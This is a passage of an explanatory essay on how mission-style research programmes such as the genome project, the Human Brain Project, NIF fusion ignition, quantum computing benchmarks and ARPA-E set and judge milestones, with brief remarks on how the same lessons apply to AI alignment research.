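The first decade was disappointing. In 2010 Nina Paynter and colleagues tested a score made from 101 genetic variants that earlier studies had linked to heart disease or its risk factors. Among more than 19,000 women followed for a median of 12 years, the score did not improve predictions that already used ordinary risk factors. The same year, Collins wrote in *Nature* that the effects on clinical medicine had so far been modest. Most common diseases turned out to involve very many variants, each with a small effect, so finding a gene rarely led straight to a test or a drug.

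Later results were better, though uneven. Doctors now sequence the DNA of children with unexplained illnesses and often find the cause, and they choose some cancer drugs by the mutations in a tumour. In 2003 researchers traced very high cholesterol in some French families to the gene *PCSK9*, and drugs that block its protein reached patients in 2015. In 2023 regulators approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease. It acts on a gene that genome-wide studies had pointed to in 2007 and 2008.

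The forecast for common diseases was much less accurate. Semaglutide, which has changed the treatment of diabetes, came out of research on gut hormones that began before the genome project. High blood pressure and mental illness are still treated mostly with drugs whose development relied little on genome research. Clinton's forecast about cancer has a generation or more left to come true, but so far cancer has not disappeared, though death rates have declined steadily since 2000.

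The sequence may still have been an excellent investment despite this record, but the speed of sequencing was a poor guide to the speed of medical progress. The cost of sequencing a base fell by more than 90% in about 15 years, while the cost and difficulty of developing a drug did not fall comparably.

### A brain in a computer

In January 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project as one of two research programmes to receive about €1 billion each over ten years. Its founder, Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, wanted to combine data from many laboratories into a computer simulation of the whole human brain. He expected this to help researchers study brain diseases and design new kinds of computer. In 2009 he had said that such a simulation could be built within ten years.

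Markram's group had a rough measure of progress in the size of its simulations. A timetable that *Nature* printed in 2012 ran from a simulated column of about 10,000 neurons in 2008 to a rat brain in 2014 and a human brain in 2023. By 2015 the group had published a simulation of a third of a cubic millimetre of rat brain, which contained about 31,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

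Even if the project had kept to its schedule, the number of neurons would have been a weak measure of progress. In 2009 researchers at IBM announced a simulation with more neurons than a cat's cortex, and Markram himself called it a hoax because its neurons were far too simple. A sequencing centre could check a stretch of DNA by having someone else read it again, but biologists had not agreed on what test a simulated brain had to pass or how much detail it needed. They published the wiring of the roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986, but in 2013 they still could not use it to reproduce the worm's behaviour in a computer.

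In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter, which several hundred others later signed. The immediate cause was a decision to remove a group of projects on cognition, which includes abilities such as memory and language, from the core of the programme. The signatories thought the project was too narrow and badly governed and might well fail. They asked for an independent review and threatened to boycott the project if they did not get one. Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist at University College London, called the goal of a large-scale simulation of the human brain "radically premature".

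The project appointed a mediator, Wolfgang Marquardt, who headed the Jülich research centre in Germany. His committee reported in March 2015 and agreed with the critics on most points. It recommended restoring cognitive neuroscience, concentrating on fewer aims and changing how the project was run. Markram chaired the decision-making bodies and sat on the advisory boards he reported to. This conflict of interest was much like the one in the cancer virus programme. The mediators also thought exaggerated public claims had raised unrealistic expectations.

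The project's board had already voted to dissolve the three-man executive committee that included Markram. Over the next few years the central aim changed from simulating a brain to building a shared research infrastructure of brain atlases, data, software and computing services, which opened as EBRAINS in 2019. This goal was more realistic, and reviewers could check it by looking at what existed and who used it, but the number of datasets or users did not measure how close anyone was to simulating a human brain.

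The project ended in September 2023 after spending about €607 million, two-thirds of it from the European Union. A retrospective in *Nature* that August credited it with detailed three-dimensional maps of at least 200 brain regions and work on implants to treat blindness. Its researchers had also built computer models of individual patients' brains, which a French clinical trial was testing as a way to plan epilepsy surgery. Some neuroscientists said the project had produced many useful pieces without a coherent account of the brain. Nobody had simulated a whole human brain in the detail Markram had proposed.

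## Fusion ignition and quantum computing, 1995–2026

Physicists planning the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had a test for success 12 years before the laser was ready, while neuroscientists never agreed on one for a simulated brain. To pass, the physicists had to make hydrogen nuclei fuse and release more energy than the laser had delivered. They did this in December 2022, ten years after their deadline. They were late because the computer programs they had used to plan their approach were wrong.

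Quantum computing researchers have also known since the 1990s what their machines must do before large ones can work. A theorem supports this requirement, but they still have to check its assumptions on real hardware.

### What counted as ignition

NIF's 192 laser beams enter a gold can about a centimetre long and heat its walls until they give off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the surface of a capsule a few millimetres wide at the centre of the can. As that material flies outward, it pushes the rest of the capsule inward and crushes the fuel, a mixture of two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. If the fuel gets hot and dense enough, its nuclei fuse into helium and release neutrons. The helium nuclei, also called alpha particles, then heat the surrounding fuel, and the reaction can spread through it before the capsule flies apart.

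Igniting fusion with lasers took two million joules, far more than the first estimate. Kim Budil, Livermore's director, recounted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) that John Nuckolls, who had the idea some sixty years ago, had predicted that about 1,000 joules would be enough.

Target gain is the fusion energy that comes out divided by the laser energy that goes in:

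G = E_fusion / E_laser

The laser energy here includes only the light that reaches the target, not the electricity needed to produce it. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1997) noted that specialists did not fully agree on what ignition meant, and defined it as a target gain above 1. Livermore predicted a gain of about 6 for the planned target.

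As the laser energy rose, fusion output was predicted to stay near zero and then rise sharply over a narrow range. A small flaw in the capsule or the laser beams could have the same effect as too little energy. Experimenters could therefore learn very little from a low output about how far they had to go, since they might be close to the sharp rise or far from it. The committee identified two useful intermediate milestones. At a gain of about 0.1, alpha particles would double the temperature at the fuel's centre, and at about 0.3 the reaction would start spreading into the colder fuel around it.

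### The objective that the reviewers waived

Livermore also had 12 objectives to complete on an older laser, Nova, before construction began. It had already met several, but no longer met them after the designers switched to a gas-filled can, which bent the beams and scattered light back. Another objective was to test how well a capsule held together when it imploded like an ignition target. This required shrinking the capsule's radius 20-fold, but the experimenters had reached only 10-fold.

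According to the National Academies review's executive summary, the committee considered this last objective unrealistic because no existing laser could meet it. The committee decided that the extra confidence was not worth a delay and called ignition "likely, but not guaranteed". That was a reasonable argument, since NIF itself might be the only machine that could run the test. But the committee let the project proceed without the evidence this objective was meant to provide about capsule material mixing into the fuel. This mixing later became one of the main obstacles to ignition.

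The committee expected NIF to cost $1.148 billion and to be finished in September 2003. It opened in 2009 and cost $3.5 billion.

### The campaign of 2009–2012

In 2005 JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, reviewed a plan to reach ignition by 2010. The deadline later moved to the end of September 2012. Because raw output was a poor guide, the National Ignition Campaign tracked a composite measure, the experimental ignition threshold factor (ITFX). It rose roughly in proportion to the number of neutrons and to a little more than the square of the fuel's areal density, which is its density multiplied by its thickness. An ITFX of 1 corresponded to a shot that released a megajoule (a million joules) of energy as neutrons. A value of 0.3 to 0.5 would mean that alpha particles were heating the fuel significantly.

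Livermore's physicists fitted the formula to the results of hundreds of simulated ignition targets, as the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Prospects for Inertial Fusion Energy* (2013) explains. They also used simulations to choose the design, plan the experiments and set the schedule.

*Progress Toward Ignition on the National Ignition Facility* described implosions as having improved more than 50-fold since September 2010. With ten months left, the highest ITFX was still 0.1, according to Physics Today's *NIF ignition milestone remains elusive with 10 months to go*. Both descriptions were accurate. If ITFX had grown 50-fold and needed to grow another tenfold, the campaign was more than halfway to its goal on a logarithmic scale, and reviewers thought it was roughly on plan. But equal steps on such a scale need not be equally hard, and ITFX then stalled.

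Ten outside reviewers met on May 31, 2012. Each was asked to write a separate report and estimate the chance of ignition by the end of the year, which made it harder for a confident colleague to sway the rest. David Crandall, a government adviser, summarised their views in a July memorandum (Crandall (2012), in *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign*). The reviewers praised the laser, targets and instruments, but ITFX was still 0.1, and they judged ignition that year "highly unlikely".

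Some parts of the problem looked nearly solved when measured separately. The fuel had reached 85% of the areal density required for ignition, but only a third to a half of the required pressure. The plan also called for the capsule to implode at 370 kilometres per second, but above about 300, capsule material mixed into the fuel and the neutron output fell. The best simulations had predicted that these targets would ignite, or at least show substantial alpha heating. To make the simulations match the measurements, physicists had to adjust the X-ray drive in them by up to 60%, without knowing why the adjustment was needed. The reviewers considered this gap between prediction and experiment the most important problem because it made the simulations little help in choosing what to try next.

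An ITFX value of 0.1 correctly indicated that ignition was some way off, but the expected route from 0.1 to 1 was wrong. Christopher Deeney, an official at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the weapons laboratories, acknowledged in Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* that the schedule had assumed the codes would be a good guide.

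The campaign ended on September 30 without ignition. In a presentation that year, the NNSA counted five of its seven "key milestones" as complete, although the programme had reached about a tenth of the conditions it was built to create. The two unfinished milestones were significant alpha heating and ignition.

Congress required a report by November 30, 2012, explaining the barriers to ignition and giving a plan and schedule for re-evaluating the programme. The NNSA's head also had to give a best judgement on whether NIF could ignite fuel, and to say what would happen to the weapons programme if money for ignition went to extending the life of existing warheads. The resulting three-year plan gave priority to understanding the physics, though ignition remained a goal (*Report defines new path for NIF*, 2012). Nuclear News (2013) reported that an expert review had found too many uncertainties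 to predict whether the approach would ever succeed. The missed deadline changed what the laboratory worked on but did not close the facility. If Congress had closed it, nobody would have learned that ignition was possible there.

### From 170 kilojoules to 8.6 megajoules

Over the next few years, Livermore's physicists tried gentler laser pulses that compressed the fuel less but kept the capsule more stable, and they began to see clear alpha heating. They also switched from plastic capsules to diamond ones and narrowed the tubes that fill them. By early 2021 the record was 170 kilojoules, a gain of about 0.1.

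On August 8, 2021, a shot produced 1.3 megajoules. Physics Today's *Lawrence Livermore claims a milestone in laser fusion* compared this with the 250 kilojoules the capsule had absorbed, a ratio of about 5. The ratio to the 1.9 megajoules of laser light was about 0.7. Some Livermore physicists argued that the shot counted as ignition because the fuel had heated itself faster than it lost energy. This definition is physically sensible, but the 1997 definition required a gain above 1, and having it in writing made it harder to announce success early. Attempts to repeat the shot that autumn produced at most about half as much energy.

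The team then made the capsule thicker and raised the laser energy by about 8%. On December 5, 2022, 2.05 megajoules of laser light produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. The later figures in the table come from *Igniting the future*, by IFPiLM, a Polish plasma research institute.

| Shot | Laser energy (MJ) | Fusion energy (MJ) | Target gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
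| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 |
| July 2023 | 2.05 | 3.88 | 1.9 |
| Early October 2023 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| February 2025 | 2.05 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

The last two shots used the same target design, but the second released 72% more energy. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026) attributes the difference to a better-made target and improved laser delivery. One would expect such sensitivity near the cliff in the 1997 prediction. The experiments had still not reached the predicted gain of 6.

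The record yield was 8.6 megajoules in March 2026, according to *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities* (Evangelista, 2026), a report on a meeting of the facility's users. At the meeting, NIF's director, Gordon Brunton, said that debris had damaged the laser's optics after delays in maintenance funding, so operators had temporarily limited the laser to 1.9 megajoules. With enough funding, an upgrade to 2.6 megajoules should start operating in 2032, and the laboratory expects it to yield more than 30 megajoules (Brunton, 2026, *National Ignition Facility Update*).

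### What ignition meant for power plants

NIF draws about 300 megajoules from the grid to fire the laser once, so the fusion energy released in December 2022 was about 1% of the electricity used. Even the 2025 record was less than 3%. A power plant would also have to turn the fusion heat into electricity, and would lose more than half of it on the way. To produce as much electricity as its laser uses, it needs

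G × (laser efficiency) × (generator efficiency) > 1

NIF's laser turns about 0.7% of its electricity into light on the target. With a generator that is 40% efficient, a plant using that laser would need a gain of about 370 to break even. If the laser were 10% efficient, the plant would need a gain of 25. At a gain of 100, it would use a quarter of its electricity to run that more efficient laser and could sell most of the rest.

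The 1997 committee had already written that NIF's type of laser was too inefficient for a power plant, and the National Research Council's *Interim Report* (2012) added that NIF's targets and firing rate were not designed for one either. A plant would have to fire several times a second around the clock, use targets cheap enough to use by the million, and make its own tritium. The 2022 shot provided no evidence about any of these problems.

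Ignition did settle a question still open in 2012, when some reviewers doubted that NIF had enough energy to ignite a capsule. It also served the United States, which had stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992 and paid for NIF mainly to study the physics of its ageing warheads. Brunton reports that the laboratory has since used an ignition shot to help certify that a new warhead, the W87-1, can survive a hostile environment. Ignition was therefore a good milestone for weapons research but only an early one for generating electricity.

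### Why more qubits can make things worse

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. This should make them much faster at certain problems, such as breaking some widely used codes or simulating molecules. But even in a good superconducting machine, an operation on a pair of qubits fails a few times in a thousand, and a useful program may need billions of operations.

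An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. If each copy flips with probability p, the vote is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. When p is 10%, three copies cut the error to 2.8% and five cut it to 0.9%. But when p is 60%, three copies raise the error to about 65%, and more copies raise it further. Extra copies help only when p is below the threshold of 50%.

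Nobody can copy an unknown qubit, and reading it destroys the combination of 0 and 1 it holds. In 1995 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way to correct errors despite these limits, by spreading one qubit's information over nine. Codes of this kind use extra qubits to check whether neighbouring qubits disagree, without revealing what they hold. The protected unit is called a logical qubit, and the qubits that make it up are called physical qubits.

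In the late 1990s several groups proved that if the physical error rate is below a certain threshold, adding qubits can make the logical error rate as low as desired. This result, called the threshold theorem, was not obvious because the checks themselves can go wrong. For the surface code, a grid of qubits that many laboratories use, the threshold is around 1%.

The size of a surface code is its distance, d, the smallest number of physical errors that can corrupt the logical qubit without the checks noticing. A code of distance 7 can correct any three errors. It needs 2d² − 1 physical qubits, or 97 in this case. When errors are rare and mostly independent, the logical error rate follows approximately

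ε_d ≈ A × (p / p_th)^((d+1)/2)

Here p is the physical error rate, p_th is the threshold and A is a constant. Researchers usually increase d in steps of two. Each step divides the logical error rate by the same factor, Λ, which is roughly p_th/p. The pass mark for Λ is 1, which follows from theory, as it did for Fermi's k.

### Google's result and distance 27

In February 2023, Google's quantum team reported in *Nature* that increasing the code distance from 3 to 5 had cut the logical error rate from 3.03% to 2.91% per cycle of checks. This gave a Λ of about 1.04, just above the 1 needed to pass. In December 2024, the team reported a Λ of 2.14 over distances 3, 5 and 7 on a new chip called Willow. At distance 7, the error rate was 0.143% per cycle, and the logical qubit lasted more than twice as long as the best physical qubit on the chip.

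These two numbers are enough to estimate how large a code would have to be to reach an error rate of one in a million. The rate must fall from 0.00143 to 0.000001, a factor of 1,430. The number of steps, n, must satisfy

2.14ⁿ ≥ 1,430, so n ≥ ln(1,430) / ln(2.14) ≈ 9.5

Nine steps would leave the rate at about 1.5 in a million, so it takes ten. Each step adds 2 to the distance, so ten steps raise it from 7 to 27. A logical qubit of that size needs 1,457 physical qubits. If the team halved the physical error rate, Λ would roughly double and the starting error would also fall. By the same formula, distance 15 would then be enough, which takes 449 physical qubits.

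All this assumes that the trend continues, which Google's team tested with a simpler code that corrects only one type of error and can therefore reach larger distances on a small chip. In the 2023 experiments, the error rate stopped falling at just under two in a million, because a single burst of energy had disturbed many qubits at once. This was above the one-in-a-million target, so increasing the distance would not have reached it. On the newer chip, the error rate stopped falling at about one in ten billion, because of bursts that came roughly once an hour. The theorem assumes that errors are not too strongly correlated, and only experiments can show whether a given machine meets that condition.

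An error rate of one in a million is also only an intermediate goal. Willow runs about 900,000 cycles a second, so a logical qubit with that error rate would fail about once a second, while breaking a standard encryption key would take hours or days. The final target isn't entirely fixed either. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million physical qubits. By 2025 Gidney had found a method that needed fewer than a million, a 20-fold reduction that didn't depend on better qubits. Λ still measured something that every such machine would need.

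### The race against ordinary computers

A better-known milestone was quantum supremacy, the physicist John Preskill's term for a quantum computer doing a task, useful or not, that no ordinary computer can do in a reasonable time. In October 2019 Google announced that its 53-qubit Sycamore chip had taken 200 seconds to sample the outputs of random circuits, and estimated that a leading supercomputer would need 10,000 years. IBM replied within days that 2.5 days should be enough. By 2022 a Chinese group had done the task in about 15 hours with 512 graphics processors, and later programs did it faster than Sycamore.

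So the pass mark depended on what other people's programs could do, and it moved after the announcement. A laboratory could also achieve quantum supremacy with qubits too poor for error correction. Sycamore did not correct its errors, and only about one run in 500 of its largest circuits was free of them. Adding qubits or operations to such a machine makes that share shrink exponentially. Λ, by contrast, measures whether a larger machine would be better or worse.

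The 2019 experiment did give some evidence about whether quantum computers could be scaled up. Sceptics had suggested that a new source of error might appear in larger circuits, but none had appeared at 53 qubits. Errors built up about as fast as the team had predicted from the errors of individual operations. Most people, though, heard about the estimate that a classical supercomputer would need 10,000 years for the same task, which later proved far too high.

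### DARPA's test of each company's plan

Companies now build quantum computers in very different ways, and most have a road map with encouraging dates. In July 2024 DARPA, which ran Strategic Computing, began the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative to check these plans and determine whether anyone can build a useful quantum computer by 2033. DARPA expanded it from a smaller pilot that already included Microsoft and PsiQuantum (DARPA's *Stage B Selection*).

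To get in, companies submitted written summaries and then spent a day presenting to a team of US experts, according to DARPA (2025). Accepted companies go through up to three stages. The table shows the requirements and the companies that DARPA listed as active on October 8, 2026.

| Stage | What the company must do | Maximum award | Active companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Describe a machine with a plausible path to being built | $1 million | 2 |
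| B | Write a research plan that covers its risks and the prototypes needed to reduce them | $15 million | 7 |
| C | Let a government team test whether the machine can be built as designed and work as intended | $300 million | 6 |

DARPA had moved Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ into Stage C the day before, where they joined Microsoft and PsiQuantum. All six use different kinds of qubit. Micah Stoutimore, who directs the programme, described this last stage as a shift "from plans to proof" (Stanciuc, 2026, *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*). IonQ's agreement runs through 2029, and the government team will test several generations of IonQ's machines against the company's road map. The full $300 million depends on future budgets (Edwards, 2026, *DARPA Adds 4 Companies to QBI's Final Stage*).

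Joe Altepeter, who managed the programme in 2025, said in a video quoted in GIXtools' *DARPA backs multiple quantum paths in benchmarking initiative* that his team would do whatever it could to show that the companies' plans would not work, but would be "honest brokers". In NIF's campaign, by contrast, the laboratory that wanted ignition also produced the simulations that predicted it. Some AI companies have also let in outside assessors recently, though on different terms.

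The staged design has other advantages. DARPA does not rank the companies, so any number of them can pass. Writing a plausible plan costs far less than building a machine, and the agency commits large sums only after studying the plan. The testers examine components, subsystems and algorithms as the companies develop them, and Altepeter promised in Data Center Dynamics' *DARPA announces 15 companies selected for first phase* that they would not slow the companies down. A company must pass each stage to get more money from DARPA, but one that fails can continue with its own.

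DARPA's final test is harder to apply than a threshold for gain or error rate. The agency counts a quantum computer as useful if the value of its computing exceeds its cost. This is closer to what the public wants than Λ is, but someone has to estimate how much the answers will be worth and how well ordinary computers could produce them by the time the machine is built. The second estimate can be badly wrong, as it was when Google claimed that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years to match its Sycamore processor, which turned out to be far too high.

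DARPA considers it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed by 2033, partly because the obstacles differ between technologies and companies. DARPA has not published estimates for individual companies, but as an illustration, if six companies each had an independent 15% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 62%. If they all depended on the same unsolved problem, it could be as low as 15%. The six companies use different hardware, which supports DARPA's view, but they all need error correction, and Microsoft is supplying Atom Computing with codes for it.

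Outsiders can see which companies have advanced because the companies publicize it. IonQ's chief executive called its entry into Stage C "a significant vote of confidence", though the company had only qualified for the hardest tests. Failures are much harder to see. DARPA shares its findings with other parts of the government, and its public list omits any company that has finished one stage and is waiting for its next contract. More than 20 companies have gone through the evaluation and 15 were on the October list, but outsiders cannot tell from the list which of the others failed and which were waiting.

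## What studies of mission programmes say about dividing a goal

After Apollo, many Americans asked why a country that could put people on the Moon could not fix its inner-city schools. In his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*, the economist Richard Nelson attributed this partly to a difference in knowledge. Engineers in 1961 knew roughly how to build a Moon rocket, but nobody knew a reliable way to turn a bad school into a good one. Nelson accepted that politics mattered, but thought this difference was missing from the usual explanations, which were that the government lacked the will or the money, or that powerful groups stood in the way.

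Nelson (2011), in *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, found the same contrast more than 30 years later. People had learned to prevent or cure many diseases that used to kill or cripple, but had made little progress in how they educate children. If he is right, a government could divide the goal of better schools into milestones and still not know how to reach them.

### Three rules for a technological fix

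In 2008 Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, published three rules in *Nature* for recognising problems that research is likely to solve soon. They compared vaccination with the teaching of reading, both heavily researched fields. The university's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises the argument.

Their first rule is that the technology must largely embody the link between cause and effect. A vaccine contains nearly everything needed to prevent the disease, so it works even in a badly run health system. Learning to read depends on the teacher, the class and the child's home as well as the teaching method, so a method that succeeds in one school may fail in another.

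The second rule is that people must be able to assess the effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Doctors can count measles cases, but reading scores are harder to interpret. The average score of American 17-year-olds on a long-running national test barely rose between 1971 and 2012, from 285 points to 287. Black students gained 30 points over the same period, but much of this gain didn't show in the overall average because the mix of students had changed.

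According to the third rule, research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists. The first vaccine came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom, and researchers have had more than two centuries to build on it. The teaching of reading has no such core, because no method has stayed dominant for long.

Sarewitz and Nelson may have been too pessimistic about teaching reading. Mississippi trained its teachers to put more emphasis on the sounds that letters make, and its fourth-graders rose from 49th among the states in reading in 2013 to 9th in 2024. However, the state also made weak readers repeat third grade, which changes who takes the fourth-grade test. Statisticians disagree about how much of the rise this explains, a kind of dispute that doesn't arise with a measles vaccine.

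The rules also leave out cost. In 2008 Sarewitz and Nelson thought that machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air met all three rules, since they act directly on the cause of warming and anyone can measure how much they remove. The machines work, but they are so expensive that they still remove far less than a thousandth of the carbon dioxide people emit each year. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz treat the rules as a way to screen technologies within a wider process of choosing among them, which seems about right.

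When a problem does not meet the rules, Sarewitz and Nelson recommend describing the research as long-term exploration with a significant chance of failure, and not promising results soon. In *The Vaccine Exception* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021), Sarewitz called vaccines "an exception, not an exemplar". Scientists could quickly see whether a COVID vaccine protected people. But the benefit of a mask depended on its material, how people wore it and how close together they stood, and a century of research had done little to settle how well masks worked.

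Alignment does fairly well on the first rule. If a training method produced a trustworthy model, the developer could copy that model exactly, without having to retrain thousands of teachers. The second rule is the main obstacle, because people cannot reliably judge superhuman work. On the third rule, developers have a core of training methods to improve, though researchers disagree about whether it will carry over to superhuman AI.

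### Whether Apollo is the wrong model

Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012), in *Public R&D and social challenges*, argue that the Manhattan Project and Apollo are poor models for problems such as climate change. Each aimed at one technological capability and could end once it succeeded. The government paid for all the research and used the result itself, so it did not have to persuade anyone else to buy it. New energy technologies need private money and millions of willing users, and they have to compete with established products that powerful industries defend.

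They recommend steady support for many competing technologies, with central staff setting broad priorities and monitoring progress. They think planning the whole effort in detail is difficult or impossible, since nobody can predict when each technology will be ready to move from research to commercial development. They also want programmes to pay for trials in real use, because complex technologies usually improve through a long series of small changes after people start using them.

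Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, is much keener on missions. In the RSA's *Mission-Oriented Innovation Policy*, she argues that governments can make progress on "grand challenges" by turning them into concrete problems. In a 2018 report for the European Commission, she wrote that a mission should have a measurable target and a deadline, and should encourage several competing solutions. One of her examples, 100 carbon-neutral cities by 2030, gives builders, transport companies and councils something definite to work toward. She agrees with Nelson that social missions are harder than a Moon landing.

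The European Union adopted the cities mission in 2021. A city can earn an official label for a plan and an investment strategy years before anyone can tell whether it will reach its target. The label is a weak milestone because writing a plan is much easier than replacing a city's heating.

Both approaches work better when the target specifies a result and leaves the method open, as the genome project's map targets did. Foray and his co-authors cite case studies by Charles Edquist and Jon Mikel Zabala-Iturriagagoitia, who found that governments buying new technology do better to specify how it must perform than to prescribe its technical details. But to do this, the buyer has to understand the technology and its setting very well. The organisers of a prize for highly fuel-efficient cars revised the winning criteria several times, even though fuel efficiency sounds easy to measure.

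Alignment has features of both kinds of problem. A developer that pays for the research can also use the result, as NASA did. But other developers would have to adopt a successful method too, and the work would have to continue after one success because each new model might behave differently.

### Exams and readiness levels

George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote eight questions that the agency still uses to judge proposals. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* lists them. The first seven cover the aim, stated without jargon; how people do it today; what is new and why it should succeed; who would care; the risks; the cost; and the time needed. The eighth is "What are the mid-term and final 'exams' to check for success?" ARPA-H (2024), the US agency for ambitious health research, uses the same eight and adds others, including one about access for patients.

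To answer the last question, a proposer must commit to tests before receiving funding. The value of those tests depends on the answer to the third question, about why the approach should succeed. DARPA tested its driverless vehicle every year in the 1980s, but nobody had a good reason to think that a faster vehicle would be more intelligent. The eight questions also don't cover who will judge the tests or what will happen if the project fails them.

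Technology readiness levels are a more standardised kind of exam. NASA began developing them in the 1970s and settled on nine levels in the 1990s.

| Level | What engineers have shown |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | The basic principle, then an idea for using it |
| 3 | The critical function works in analysis and experiments |
| 4 | Components work in a laboratory |
| 5–6 | Components, then a prototype, work in a relevant environment |
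| 7 | A prototype works in the real environment, such as space |
| 8 | The finished system passes its qualification tests |
| 9 | The system has worked on a real mission |

Technology readiness levels work well as gates. In 1999 Congress's auditors recommended that the Pentagon bring key technologies to about level 7 before committing to develop a weapon. A 2006 law set a somewhat lower standard for major programmes, requiring officials to certify that the technology had worked in a relevant environment.

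A technology readiness level measures how realistic the tests have been, which is a poor guide to how much work remains. Moving from level 3 to 4 may take a month, while moving from 6 to 7 may take a decade. Parts that have each reached level 6 may also fail when engineers combine them. Alignment methods would stop advancing around level 5, because the relevant test environment is a superhuman system and researchers disagree about whether weaker models are a fair substitute.

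### What managers do after a missed milestone

The law requires ARPA-E, the Energy Department's version of DARPA, to set gates, which the agency calls go/no-go milestones. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney analysed ARPA-E's internal records, including those of 440 completed projects, for the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). The average award was $2.3 million.

Every quarter, a manager rated each project green if it was on track, yellow if it had missed milestones but could recover, and red if it had missed go/no-go milestones and might not recover. About 55% of the ratings were green, 38% yellow and 7% red. The table below shows how the ratings changed from one quarter to the next.

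| Rating now | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

If the agency had stopped every project after two red quarters in a row, it would have ended roughly two-thirds of those that turned red. Many of them might have recovered. If every red project had a 66% chance of staying red each quarter, about 81% would improve at least once within a year (1 − 0.66⁴ ≈ 0.81). The managers stopped only 25 of the 440 projects early, and 22 of those were red at the end.

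They changed milestones far more often. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and the share with any change was probably higher, because the database did not reliably record revised targets or dates. When a team missed a milestone, the manager tried to find out why, and might then lower the target, postpone the milestone or drop it. If a team met its milestones easily, the manager might make later ones harder.

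This is a sensible way to run uncertain research, but it makes the colours harder to interpret. A project could go from red to green because the work improved or because the manager had relaxed the target. The agency did not systematically record the reasons for changes, and there was no comparison group of projects without active managers. The records therefore show that managers acted on milestones, but not how much this improved the results. The colours would have been easier to interpret if the agency had kept the original target next to the revised one, with a sentence explaining the change.

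Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, found that managers changed projects more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose budget or schedule managers had cut were also less likely to produce short-term research outputs than uncut projects of similar final size. The managers may have correctly identified the weaker projects, but the cuts themselves may also have disrupted the work.

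A 2020 study in *Nature Energy* followed 25 start-ups that ARPA-E had funded in 2010. They were stronger at patenting than the comparison groups, but did not do significantly better commercially than other clean-energy start-ups with similar early investment. The agency objected that the study left out companies that grew out of university research it had sponsored, according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*.

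### Funding that tolerates early failure

Frequent milestones can discourage people from trying anything that may take years to work. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studies this by comparing two ways of funding biologists in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) supports a person for five years at a time, lets them change direction, and is lenient at the first review. Someone who loses the funding gets about two years to wind down. A standard NIH grant pays for a defined project, usually for three to five years, and is hard to renew without results.

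The economists compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They weighted the comparison group to resemble the HHMI scientists before their appointments. The HHMI scientists published about 39% more papers than one would otherwise expect, and 96% more papers that ranked among the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than their own least-cited earlier work. This suggests that they were taking more risks, since a group that was simply more talented should have had fewer such papers.

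But HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, and it also gave them generous funding and prestige, so the study cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of tolerating failure. Manso and Florian Ederer later ran a randomised experiment in which people managed a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. Those paid only for profits in the last ten rounds explored more, and found the best strategy more often, than those paid for profits throughout. The result supports tolerance of failure as the explanation, although managing a simulated lemonade stand is very different from doing scientific research.

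ARPA-E's managers stopped only about 6% of projects early, so ARPA-E is more like HHMI than it seems. Both can be patient because a failed research project wastes little more than its own budget. By contrast, launching astronauts on an engine that has failed its test could kill them. An AI developer can likewise tolerate a missed milestone in an alignment experiment and still refuse to build a more dangerous model until it has passed a gate.

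### The three rules applied to earlier programmes

The answers in the last table are judgements, and they are easier to make with hindsight. In 1964 the planners of the cancer virus programme could have argued that they met the first rule, because they were looking for a vaccine, which is Sarewitz and Nelson's own model of a good fix. The third rule has exceptions. Fermi's group succeeded with a strong theory and no existing core to improve, while DARPA improved expert systems but did not achieve machine intelligence that way.

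| Programme | Does the technology embody cause and effect? | Are the effects easy to assess? | Was there a core to improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Yes | Yes | No, but theory was strong |
| Apollo | Yes | Yes | Yes, existing rockets |
| War on cancer | Rarely in 1971 | Partly; death rates respond slowly | Partly, a few treatments |
| Strategic Defense Initiative | No, the enemy could adapt | Not without a war | Partly, early interceptors |
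| Strategic Computing | No | For tasks, but not for intelligence | Yes, but a poor one |
| Human Genome Project | For sequencing, but not for cures | For sequencing; less so for cures | Yes, sequencing methods |
| Human Brain Project | No | No | Partly, small simulations |
| National Ignition Facility | Yes, but the codes misled | Yes | Yes, smaller lasers |
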